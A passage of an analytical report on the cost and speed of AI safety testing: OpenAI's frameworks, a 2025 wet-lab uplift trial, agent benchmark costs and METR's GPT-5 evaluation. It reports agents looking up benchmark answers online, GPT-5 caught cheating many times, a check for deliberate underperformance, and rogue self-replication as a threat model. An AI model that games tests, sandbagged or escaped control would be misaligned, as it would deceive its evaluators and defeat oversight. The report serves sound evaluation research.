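A false negative in the first stage is a dangerous model that the automated tests fail to flag. Its expected cost can be added to the earlier formula, in which *a* was the cost of an automated run, *e* the cost of an expert campaign and *s* the share of releases that get one. Let *p* be the share of updates that really cross a threshold, *m* the share of those that the automated tests miss, *f* the rate of false alarms on harmless updates, and *H* the damage from a miss. Then:

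*expected cost per update = a + s·e + p·m·H*, where *s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f*

Suppose that *a* = 0.5 and *e* = 4 as before, that 2% of updates cross a threshold, and that the tests miss a quarter of those and wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Experts then examine 11.3% of updates, and testing costs an average of 0.95 per update, compared with 4.5 if every update went to the experts. The two-stage procedure saves about 3.55 per update, but one in every 200 updates is dangerous and gets through.

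The saving is worthwhile only if a miss does less than about 710 units of damage, which is the cost of about 177 expert campaigns. If a campaign cost $1 million, that would be $177 million. The harms in OpenAI's framework are far larger. They involve thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If such a disaster cost $200 billion, one for every 1,100 or so missed models would be enough to cancel the saving. The rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that experts catch everything, but it shows how much the result depends on *m*.

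OpenAI's framework contains no estimate of *m*. To estimate it, a developer has to send experts some models that passed the automated tests as well as flagged ones, because the missed models are among those that passed. OpenAI plans "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests but doesn't commit to a schedule, whereas Anthropic's early scaling policy fixed testing intervals. With GPT-4o, people noticed something that the automated tests had missed. They would never have tried the model if OpenAI had called them in only after an automated warning.

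If OpenAI wrongly places a model below High, the footnote's exemption ordinarily covers the versions derived from it, so one error can affect several releases.

In May 2026, OpenAI added to these rules by publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law. The Preparedness Framework remained "the foundation" of its approach, according to OpenAI (2026). Under the newer framework, OpenAI can choose to run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, to find out whether the model needs more safeguards or a revised safety report.

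For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides every six months whether to revise the report. It won't revise the report if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe under the European code of practice. A company that releases new models so often that a better one is always a few weeks away could skip every scheduled revision, although each new model would need its own report.

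After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed an approach that went beyond the Preparedness Framework. By November, it required one safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that these requirements slow releases.

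### Several models in one release

A single launch can also contain several models. The GPT-5 family of August 2025 had two main models, gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking, smaller versions of both, and gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that spends more computing power on each answer. OpenAI concentrated on the two main models in its system card and put evaluations of the others in an appendix. An expert campaign for each of the six named versions would have cost 24 of the invented units used above, compared with 8 for the two main models.

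OpenAI's framework offers a way to run fewer such tests. Staff are supposed to test for dangerous abilities at the most capable settings, with the best available tools, and with a version that almost never refuses. If that version stays below a threshold, the weaker sizes and lower settings probably do too. OpenAI used the same argument for GPT-4.1, but here it applies within one family of models.

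Anthropic could use the same shortcut in September 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two models share weights, so a test of the helpful-only version gives evidence about the underlying abilities of both. But their safeguards differ, so a test of what Fable refuses can't replace a test of Mythos, just as SecureBio could not judge one set of safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra by testing another.

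## The 2025 wet-lab trial: a human uplift study slower than model releases

A Deep Dive, the second stage of testing under OpenAI's framework, can include laboratory studies. The largest public study of this kind tested whether language models help beginners do practical work in a biology laboratory. The research nonprofit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and the results came out six months later.

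Benchmarks could not show how much AI would help beginners do laboratory work. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the trial's authors. But beginners still have to carry out the advice they get, and laboratory work depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. Experts disagreed about how much the lack of it would hold beginners back.

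### How the trial worked

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. One group of 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The other 77 could use the internet and any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and these models ran without safety classifiers.

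Each participant worked alone for four hours a day, five days a week, for up to 39 sessions. The researchers set goals and provided a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the main stages of producing a virus from its known genetic sequence. The team used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody worked on a dangerous virus.

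The primary endpoint, the measure chosen in advance to judge the trial, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues registered it publicly before the sessions began, so they couldn't switch to a more flattering measure later. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them. The team lowered one success threshold after the trial, but before learning who had been in which group.

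### The result and what it rules out

Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance, and two more successes in the first group would have reversed it. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a success rate about three-quarters lower with language models to one more than two and a half times as high.

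The separate tasks gave more information because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five. The gap was widest in cell culture, at 69% against 55%, but fell just short of statistical significance. The group with language models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% chance of lying in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. The earlier interval, which describes the whole core sequence, has the same upper limit by coincidence.

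The second interval makes a fivefold improvement on a typical task very unlikely, at least for novices like these using mid-2025 models for eight weeks. It doesn't rule out a doubling, no effect or a slight disadvantage. It is weaker evidence than the primary endpoint, because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

The interval also does not cover people who are better at using language models. Participants had only four hours of training with the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. But participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, so heavier use alone might not have helped. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

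The result still surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median forecast was that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with language models. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After learning the outcome, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

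### What the trial cost

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR. It was funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and two charitable funders, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Anthropic says in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it co-sponsored the study through the Forum. Developers therefore helped pay for a test of their own products, although public registration and blind assessment limited their influence on the result.

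No itemised budget is public, but the study's design shows where the expense came from:

- **Laboratory:** The team needed a space equipped for moderate-risk biological work, with separate areas for the two groups and a morning and an afternoon shift.
- **Supervision:** Safety officers watched participants throughout, two coordinators carried samples to the assessors, and an independent committee of three ruled on who had attended enough sessions to count.
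- **Recruitment:** The team advertised across greater Boston for people who could spare eight weeks, then paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.
- **Ethics and safety review:** An ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the protocol. An advisory board also considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous.
- **Time per participant:** The 39 sessions added up to 156 hours each, on top of safety training and the introduction to language models.

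The trial was expensive because it needed many people for a long time. It offered almost 24,000 participant-hours, while GPT-4's expert red-teamers worked at most about 2,000 hours by the earlier estimate. The budget comes to about $12,400 per participant, or $80 an hour, including the laboratory and staff. That is less than the $100 an hour that many GPT-4 experts received in fees alone.

METR argues in its post that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such a study. It estimates the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, which is more than the trial cost. But a developer can rerun a benchmark on its next model for little more than the price of computing, while repeating the trial requires new novices because the first ones have had eight weeks of practice.

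The post also describes most of the trial's costs as fixed, because giving participants access to one more model is easy. However, adding a model does not produce a separate result for it, because participants switched freely between models and the trial measured the effect of having all of them. Measuring one new model by itself would require another group of participants of about the same size.

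### Why rare success needs a large sample

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates: 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. They wanted a 90% chance of detecting that difference and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the approximate number of participants needed in each group, *n*:

*n = 8.56 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

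Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the success rates without and with language models, and 8.56 follows from the two error rates. The planned figures give 8.56 × (0.153 + 0.241) / 0.216², or about 73 people after rounding up. The team's own calculation gave about 75, and it recruited almost exactly that many. The same formula shows what happens when success is rarer:

| Success with internet only | Success with language models | Participants per group |
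|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 73 |
| 6.6% | 19.8% | 109 |
| 6.6% | 13.2% | 347 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,242 |

Detecting a doubling of the internet group's actual success rate would take 694 people across two groups. At $12,400 per person, that would cost about $8.6 million, or somewhat less if design and management costs did not grow with the number of participants.

Most participants fail in both groups, so the comparison rests on the few who succeed. When success is rare, halving the success rate roughly doubles the sample needed to detect the same relative improvement. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

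Requiring several successes in a row makes the endpoint even rarer. If participants have a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, only one in eight will complete all three. Researchers need fewer participants if they measure single tasks or intermediate steps, but these measurements reveal less about whether a beginner could finish the whole job. A longer trial might also raise the success rate, but the results would come later.

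### Six record-setting models before publication

The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, 180 days later. In that time, six models set a new record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, going by the release dates and scores in Epoch AI's table. They were GPT-5 Pro in October, Gemini 3 Pro in November, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro in December, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex in February. The two December models came out on the same day, as did the two February models, so counting only the best model of each day gives four records.

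Together, these records raised the top score from 150.0 to 155.9, but some of the gains were tiny. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, well within the margin of error. Even GPT-5 reached the participants only on 7 August, when about two of the eight weeks remained. For most of the trial, their best model was o3, which scored 147.1.

When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten scaling policy in February 2026, it cited this trial as an example of evidence that "remains ambiguous", partly because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company said it needed such studies because its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Those tests therefore no longer supported a strong argument that the risk was low, but they didn't prove that it was high either. Needing slower studies makes testing each model more expensive, however often the company releases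 one.

A faster trial would shorten the delay only a little, since the sessions took 57 days and the wait for publication was more than three times as long. A developer that ran its own trial could read the results before publication, but the eight weeks of laboratory work alone are longer than developers typically wait to release a finished model, which METR puts at days or a few weeks.

Running such a trial for every release would also be impractical. Anthropic's 13 launches in 50 weeks would have required 13 trials, costing about $25 million in total. Anthropic, which recently raised $65 billion in a single funding round, could afford this, but it would have had to keep two trials running at once all year, each with its own laboratory, staff and 153 novices.

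METR's post instead proposes a trial every six months, to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on each model still predict what people can do. At the 2025 price, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. Several companies could share that cost, but if Anthropic paid all of it, it would come to about $290,000 per launch.

The proposal assumes that a developer can act on bad news that arrives after release. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it runs on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights people have downloaded. The post acknowledges this limit. It also suggests that, if the evidence had to be more current, researchers could recruit new participants continuously and give them each new model as it appeared.

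### Shorter trials, question sets and expert grading

Anthropic had used a much shorter uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, five weeks before the laboratory trial began. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use a Claude model without safeguards. According to the model's system card, biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

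The internet group scored 25% on average, and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. The result was below 2.8 but too close to it for Anthropic to rule out danger, so the company released the model with stricter safeguards. Every participant's plan still contained critical mistakes.

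If three groups of ten worked two eight-hour days, this trial took 480 participant-hours, about a fiftieth of the laboratory trial. But the groups were too small to give a precise result. Anthropic reports each average with a margin of plus or minus 13 points. If the true averages lay at opposite ends of those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Both of Anthropic's limits fall between these extremes.

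Small trials can also give confusing trends. Anthropic later ran a written virology trial on several models and counted the critical failures in participants' work. *Section 2*, a set of notes on the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports an average of 5.6 failures with Claude Opus 4.5, 6.6 with the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with the still newer Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful than its predecessor, or the participants may have differed.

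Written trials also don't test laboratory skill, and a participant can describe a technique correctly without being able to perform it. Anthropic's 2024 pilot did use a real laboratory, but it had only eight participants and tested basic tasks. Anthropic reported no benefit from Claude and said that even the internet-only group did surprisingly well. With so few participants, the pilot could hardly have detected a benefit.

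Few developers had published even a small trial by then. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic.

Once someone has written a question set and tested people on it for comparison, testing a new model requires no more participants. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions about biological weapons for Anthropic. Novices, intermediates and specialists answered them in summer 2024, and Anthropic could compare a model's answers with theirs. Outside experts still had to grade each new model's answers by hand. Automatic grading is cheaper, but Anthropic already considered the automatically graded Virology Capabilities Test saturated in May 2025. Experts had averaged 22.1% on it, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher.

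Expert grading also makes it harder to compare models over time. When Deloitte updated its rubric for the written trial, it had to regrade the earlier results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Anthropic could compare them with the new ones. Deloitte's specialists also spent three days questioning Claude Opus 4 directly. They found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but they did not measure how much better a novice would do with its help.

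A trial on computers is a middle option between a question set and a laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a trial that tested two groups of novices on eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who could program, did longer computer-based tasks, typically one each. This avoids the cost of a laboratory, but the first group took about as long as the participants in Cambridge.

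### Whether an old trial still applies to new models

If a trial finds that a language model helps novices succeed, a more capable model will probably help them at least as much, so a developer can plan safeguards for it without a new trial. A null result, meaning no clear effect, applies only to the models tested, because the next model may remove whatever held people back.

Research on written plans supports this distinction. Anthropic notes that a 2023 experiment similar in design to its own found no significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with only the internet. Less than two years later, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored far higher than those without it. A developer that had reused the 2023 result would have underestimated the newer model.

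Whether newer models would change the laboratory trial's result depends on why the participants failed. Newer models could make a large difference if the advice was wrong, but better written advice would change little if the participants lacked manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques as well as read about them.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often wrong. In one example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. They also found that advice became more accurate between the two years. This weakens the case for applying the null result to current models, but it doesn't show that novices would now succeed, because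 nobody in the analysis carried out the improved advice.

Forecasters who had seen the 2025 result still expected slow change. They predicted that 7% of the group with language models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030, according to Parry and colleagues. If these forecasts are right, the 2025 result will remain roughly correct for several years. But the forecasters' first prediction for that group was about five times too high, and they may now have overcorrected.

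Positive results also have limits. A model that is stronger overall may be no better at a particular biological task, as the failure counts for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 suggest. The trials also removed some or all safeguards, so they measure what a model can contribute rather than what a customer could get from it.

A repeat of the trial would still need its own control group. The internet group's success rate should stay current longer, because those participants weren't using language models, and reusing it would let researchers recruit half as many people. But only five of the 76 people in that group succeeded, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. If 14% of participants succeeded with a new model, researchers could not tell whether the model had helped them or whether novices succeed that often without it.

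## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: what agent tests cost to run

Computing power is the main cost of rerunning a benchmark on a new model. That cost has grown as developers have moved from question sets to tests of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Princeton University, gives an unusually detailed account of such tests. It covers 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total.

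The nine benchmarks measure ability at ordinary work, such as using websites, fixing software, reproducing published research and serving airline customers. None of them tests hacking or weapons, so $40,000 is not the price of a safety evaluation. The cost figures are still relevant, because safety evaluations of agents use computing power in the same way.

### Why a rollout costs more than an answer

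The cost of running a benchmark on one model is the product of four numbers:

*cost = tasks × repeats × tokens per rollout × price per token*

A token is a word or part of a word, and companies charge for their models by the token. The number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token is *a* in the formula for yearly testing costs, the cost of running an automated suite on one variant.

The leaderboard's rollouts used about 2.5 billion tokens, or roughly 115,000 each, whereas a model might need only a thousand to read and answer an exam question. The average price was $16 per million tokens, or about $1.84 per rollout.

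Agents use so many tokens partly because the model typically rereads the whole conversation before each step. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000, or 55,000 tokens, over ten steps. Over forty steps it reads 820,000, about 15 times as many tokens for four times the steps. Many providers charge less for text the model has already processed, so the bill rises more slowly than the token count.

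*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collected the cost of individual runs from the leaderboard. A run is one agent's attempt at every task in a benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Serves airline customers | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | Solves programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |
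| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions by searching the web | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes software faults | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Uses websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The number of tasks explains little of the difference in cost. Fixing 50 software bugs typically cost three times as much as solving 307 programming problems, probably because the agent has to explore a large codebase before it can change anything.

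The $40,000 also leaves out one of the most expensive combinations, Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues did not run it because they expected it to cost about $20,000, which would have raised their total by half.

### Why higher spending did not reliably buy better scores

The cost of running a given benchmark depends on the model's price and on the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a model into an agent). Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577.

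Ghosh, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* that the cheaper agent was also slightly more accurate, at 42% against 40%. They give a starker example from GAIA, where one agent cost $2,828 and scored 28.5%, while another cost $1,686 and scored 57.6%.

Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve accuracy either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 cases, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. Agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate on six of the nine benchmarks, but how they used the tokens mattered. Agents that checked their own answers succeeded more often, while others got stuck in loops or ignored an instruction and still failed.

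A company choosing an agent for its own use can save money by picking a cheap one that works. A safety tester has a harder task, because they need the setup in which the model performs best and nobody knows in advance which one that is. Claude models did better with one of the two web scaffolds and OpenAI's models with the other. Trying two scaffolds at two reasoning settings takes four runs instead of one, and the tester has to repeat the process for the next model.

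Some of the money also goes on runs that turn out to be useless. After paying for one set of customer-service tests, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to discard the results. They found the fault by having a language model read the rollout records, which revealed problems that the scores alone would not have shown. Some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online, and some had booked flights with the wrong credit card.

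Spending more can speed up this kind of testing, though it could hardly have sped up the laboratory trial. Kapoor and colleagues cut testing time from weeks to hours by running rollouts on hundreds of virtual machines at once. Outside testers of unreleased models often can't do this. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, they may have to share a single connection with a usage limit, so they reach the limit before finishing the tests they planned.

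### What repeats add

On most of the leaderboard's benchmarks, each agent attempted each task only once. Ghosh and colleagues calculate that eight attempts per task would raise the total cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

The paper supports the case for repeats with a result from the customer-service benchmark. An agent's score can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% if a task counts only when the agent succeeds eight times in a row. If the agent had an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass only 1.7% of tasks under this stricter rule. The 25% therefore suggests that it solves some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally, which a single attempt at each task cannot show.

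An attacker who fails can try again, which gives safety testers another reason to repeat tasks. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. Eight attempts have only a 34% chance of revealing this ability, and the tester would need 45 for a 90% chance.

Repeating tasks can be an expensive way to get a more accurate average score. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) recommend repeating tasks only until the random variation within each task is small compared with the variation between tasks. For example, suppose an agent solves about half of 50 tasks, and randomness within tasks accounts for half of the variance in its results. One attempt per task gives a standard error of 7.1 percentage points. Eight attempts per task reduce it to 5.3 points for eight times the price. One attempt at each of 100 tasks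 would reduce it to 5.0 points for twice the price, plus the work of writing 50 more tasks.

### Smaller tests, rankings and danger thresholds

Testers can also save money by using fewer tasks, which works very well for question sets. Testing 30 models on HELM, a large collection of question sets that Stanford researchers published in 2022, cost about $100,000 in total. Perlitz and colleagues (2023) then showed in *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* that most of the questions added little to the ranking. Ghosh and colleagues estimated that testers could cut the cost by a factor of 100 to 200 and still get nearly the same ranking. Even the full HELM couldn't determine which model was best, because it could separate models only into groups of about two.

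Question sets can be shortened so much because they start with thousands of questions, many of which distinguish between models in the same way. Researchers have cut one popular set from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. An agent benchmark may have only 50 tasks, which leaves much less room for cuts. The tasks also vary more, each result depends partly on luck, and a selection that works with one scaffold may not work with another.

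Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reasoning comes from the theory of exam design. If an agent has a probability *p* of solving a task, the result gives information about the agent's ability in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and about 0.05 when *p* is 5%, so a task of medium difficulty gives about as much information as five very hard ones.

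The method removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, making a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. Ghosh and colleagues give a similar range of 2 to 3.5 times.

The smaller test predicts agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. Even when Ndzomga applied the method to agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, it put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Its predictions of the full score explained 90% of the variation between agents in the easiest conditions, but only 65% with an unfamiliar scaffold. On Online Mind2Web, the predictions were worse than assigning every agent the average score.

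A ranking is enough when a developer argues, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that a new model is weaker than one already found safe. It isn't enough for a model that sets a record, which is also the kind most likely to cross a danger threshold. Such a model could be slightly or far better than the previous leader, and evaluators can tell only from its score whether it has crossed the threshold.

Ndzomga's method also discards tasks that hardly any earlier model could solve, which are the tasks where a dangerous new ability would show up. In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 341 tasks in formal mathematics, where a program checks every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved 281 of them, including 66 that none of the other eight models solved. A test built by Ndzomga's method from the other eight models' results would have left out all 66.

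Another way of choosing tasks preserves scores better. In *Evaluating More with Less*, Asgari, van Deursen and colleagues (2026) sorted tasks into categories by features such as length and type, then took one from each category in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex on a 500-task programming benchmark, 100 tasks gave a score within 0.8 percentage points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. This is one of their better examples, and the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks at that sample size. An error of 0.8 points would matter only if the score were very close to the threshold. The same reduction would leave a 50-task benchmark with ten tasks, each worth ten points.

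### Falling prices and rising bills

Testing the best models can become more expensive even as AI prices fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined prices from April 2024 to November 2025 on three benchmarks, covering science questions, competition mathematics and programming. It found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

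Both trends hold because the second one follows a different model each year. The price per token fell, but newer models were often larger and used many more tokens to reason. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but a small improvement in the record score takes 100 times as much computation, so testing the record holder costs ten times as much.

The range of 3 to 18 is imprecise because only five to seven models per benchmark set a record in the data. The average cost of a run across all models also stayed roughly flat on the programming benchmark. A developer that releases a small model with last year's abilities can therefore test it more cheaply than before, while one that releases the strongest model yet will probably pay more. For the developer of the strongest model, *a* rises even if the company releases no more models than before.

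In November 2026, Arnal and colleagues reported that 3,069 rollouts of current models cost $125,606 at public prices, or about $41 each, compared with less than $2 on the leaderboard a year earlier. Their tasks were proofs, which were much longer than most of the leaderboard's tasks, so the two figures don't measure a price trend. Each rollout had a $200 limit. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 180 of the tasks and Claude Fable 5 solved 181, but on the tasks that every model solved, Fable's typical cost was more than eight times that of the cheapest model.

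Failed rollouts made up 45% of the total but accounted for 62% of the cost. They cost $57 on average, twice as much as successful ones, because agents that found no solution kept working, and the researchers told those that gave up early to continue. In a safety test, failure is the reassuring result, so showing that a model can't do something may cost more than showing that it can.

Eight attempts at every task would have cost about $1 million, but repeats might have added little in this case. When Arnal and colleagues ran two of the models three times on a sample of 72 tasks, each model got the same result all three times on 69 of them.

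### Tests for dangerous abilities

Tests for dangerous abilities can cost more than ordinary benchmarks because their tasks need special equipment or materials. AI research is one of the three dangers OpenAI tracks, and testing it involves having an agent train other models. RE-Bench, METR's test of this skill, has seven tasks of up to eight hours each on one to six high-end chips. Ghosh and colleagues estimate that one pass costs $140 to $840 in chip time. METR also needed 71 attempts by human experts for comparison, which is a fixed cost.

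PaperBench, in which an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 per model, including more than $1,000 for automated grading. OpenAI built a version that costs about $4,200 and doesn't run the code. It can show whether an agent writes plausible research software, but not whether the software gives the right result. Ghosh and colleagues know of no general method for shrinking tests that involve training models.

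The tester also has to choose an inference budget, the amount of computation the model may use on each attempt. A small budget can hide an ability that will soon be cheap to use. Suppose a model can complete an attack if it spends $1,000 per attempt, but the tester stops it at $100 and so finds nothing. If the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same attack will cost $100 in 12 to 17 months. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argues that expensive tests give early warning of what many people will soon be able to afford. He estimates that testing the best models thoroughly could cost millions of dollars a year. Ghosh and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has already let agents take millions of steps to study the effect of larger budgets.

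To test a model's hacking skills, testers may use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to break into. Someone has to build and maintain the network, and a long attack on it uses many tokens. Axios reports that many leading models now score highly on routine cyber tests, so testers need harder ones. METR's general task suite is also too easy to measure the strongest models reliably.

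A client asked EquiStamp, a company that tests models for others, to build a "hard mode" of a popular cyber benchmark in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's head, Chris Canal, told Axios that his team would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. He would also be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

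Ten flaws would cost $500,000 to $1 million, or 12 to 25 times the leaderboard's total bill, before any model attempted a task. The client could spread this fixed cost over several models, but once someone publishes a flaw, it is no longer useful for this test and EquiStamp would have to buy a replacement. Canal's figures are one supplier's estimate for a proposed test.

One leading AI company dismissed Canal's concern and said its model could find new flaws by itself on the open internet. That would save the purchase price, but it would mean testing the model on other people's software. If the model found nothing, the tester wouldn't know whether there had been a flaw to find.

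### For whom the bills are large

Ghosh and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model costs $50 million to $100 million. The leaderboard's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of that, and eight repeats would bring it to at most 0.64%. Those sums also cover nine models, while a developer needs to test only its own. Arnal and colleagues' bill comes to about $14,000 per model. Even ten unpublished flaws would cost no more than 2% of a $50 million training budget. A large developer therefore can't plausibly give the price of computing as its reason for skipping an agent test, although staff time and a delayed release may cost it much more.

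Testing can cost more than training if the developer tests many checkpoints. Perlitz and colleagues noted this possibility for Pythia, a family of small models for which the research group EleutherAI released 2,464 checkpoints. For some specialised scientific models, testing costs more than training even without extra checkpoints. Ghosh and colleagues describe a benchmark that requires 80 separate training runs to assess one new design.

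Outside testers have no training budget to compare these costs with. Kapoor and colleagues had charitable funding and free credits from OpenAI, but still left out the $20,000 test. Ghosh and colleagues write that universities, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. A single GAIA run can cost more than a graduate student's annual travel budget.

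Abbas and colleagues maintain a public repository of more than 70 tests, including some for hacking and harmful behaviour by agents. Volunteers are supposed to check each new test on its full set of tasks, but they often stop after spending $100 or running 10% to 20% of the data. Abbas and colleagues warn that these partial checks can miss rare but important cases. A missed fault then affects everyone who uses the test.

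Outsiders could save money by sharing results instead of paying for the same runs again. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe a public collection of results for more than 22,000 models. They estimate that repeating those runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even without agent tests or repeated attempts. To reuse a result safely, outsiders need to know how the tester obtained it. One model scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on the same question set, depending on the software that ran the test. Yet 98% of the entries in the collection don't record which service or program ran the model. Even with sharing, someone still has to test each new release at least once.

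## METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute: outside testing in days or weeks

Outside testers can share results only for models they have access to. Before a release, the developer decides who may test the model, which version they get and how long they have it. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, which is long for this kind of testing.

### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

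METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, according to a timeline that miclchen took from METR's report. METR therefore had 22 days to produce its first results, and OpenAI had six days before the release to act on them.

METR wanted to know whether GPT-5, or models developed from it soon afterwards, could lead to a catastrophic loss of human control. It considered two ways this might happen. A model might automate AI research and speed up the development of more capable models, or it might copy itself to other computers and keep running there without permission, which METR calls rogue replication.

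A model that deliberately did badly in such an evaluation would look safer than it was. METR therefore had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning, the text in which the model works through a problem before answering. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped show that GPT-5 was probably not deliberately doing badly. It also caught the model cheating many times.

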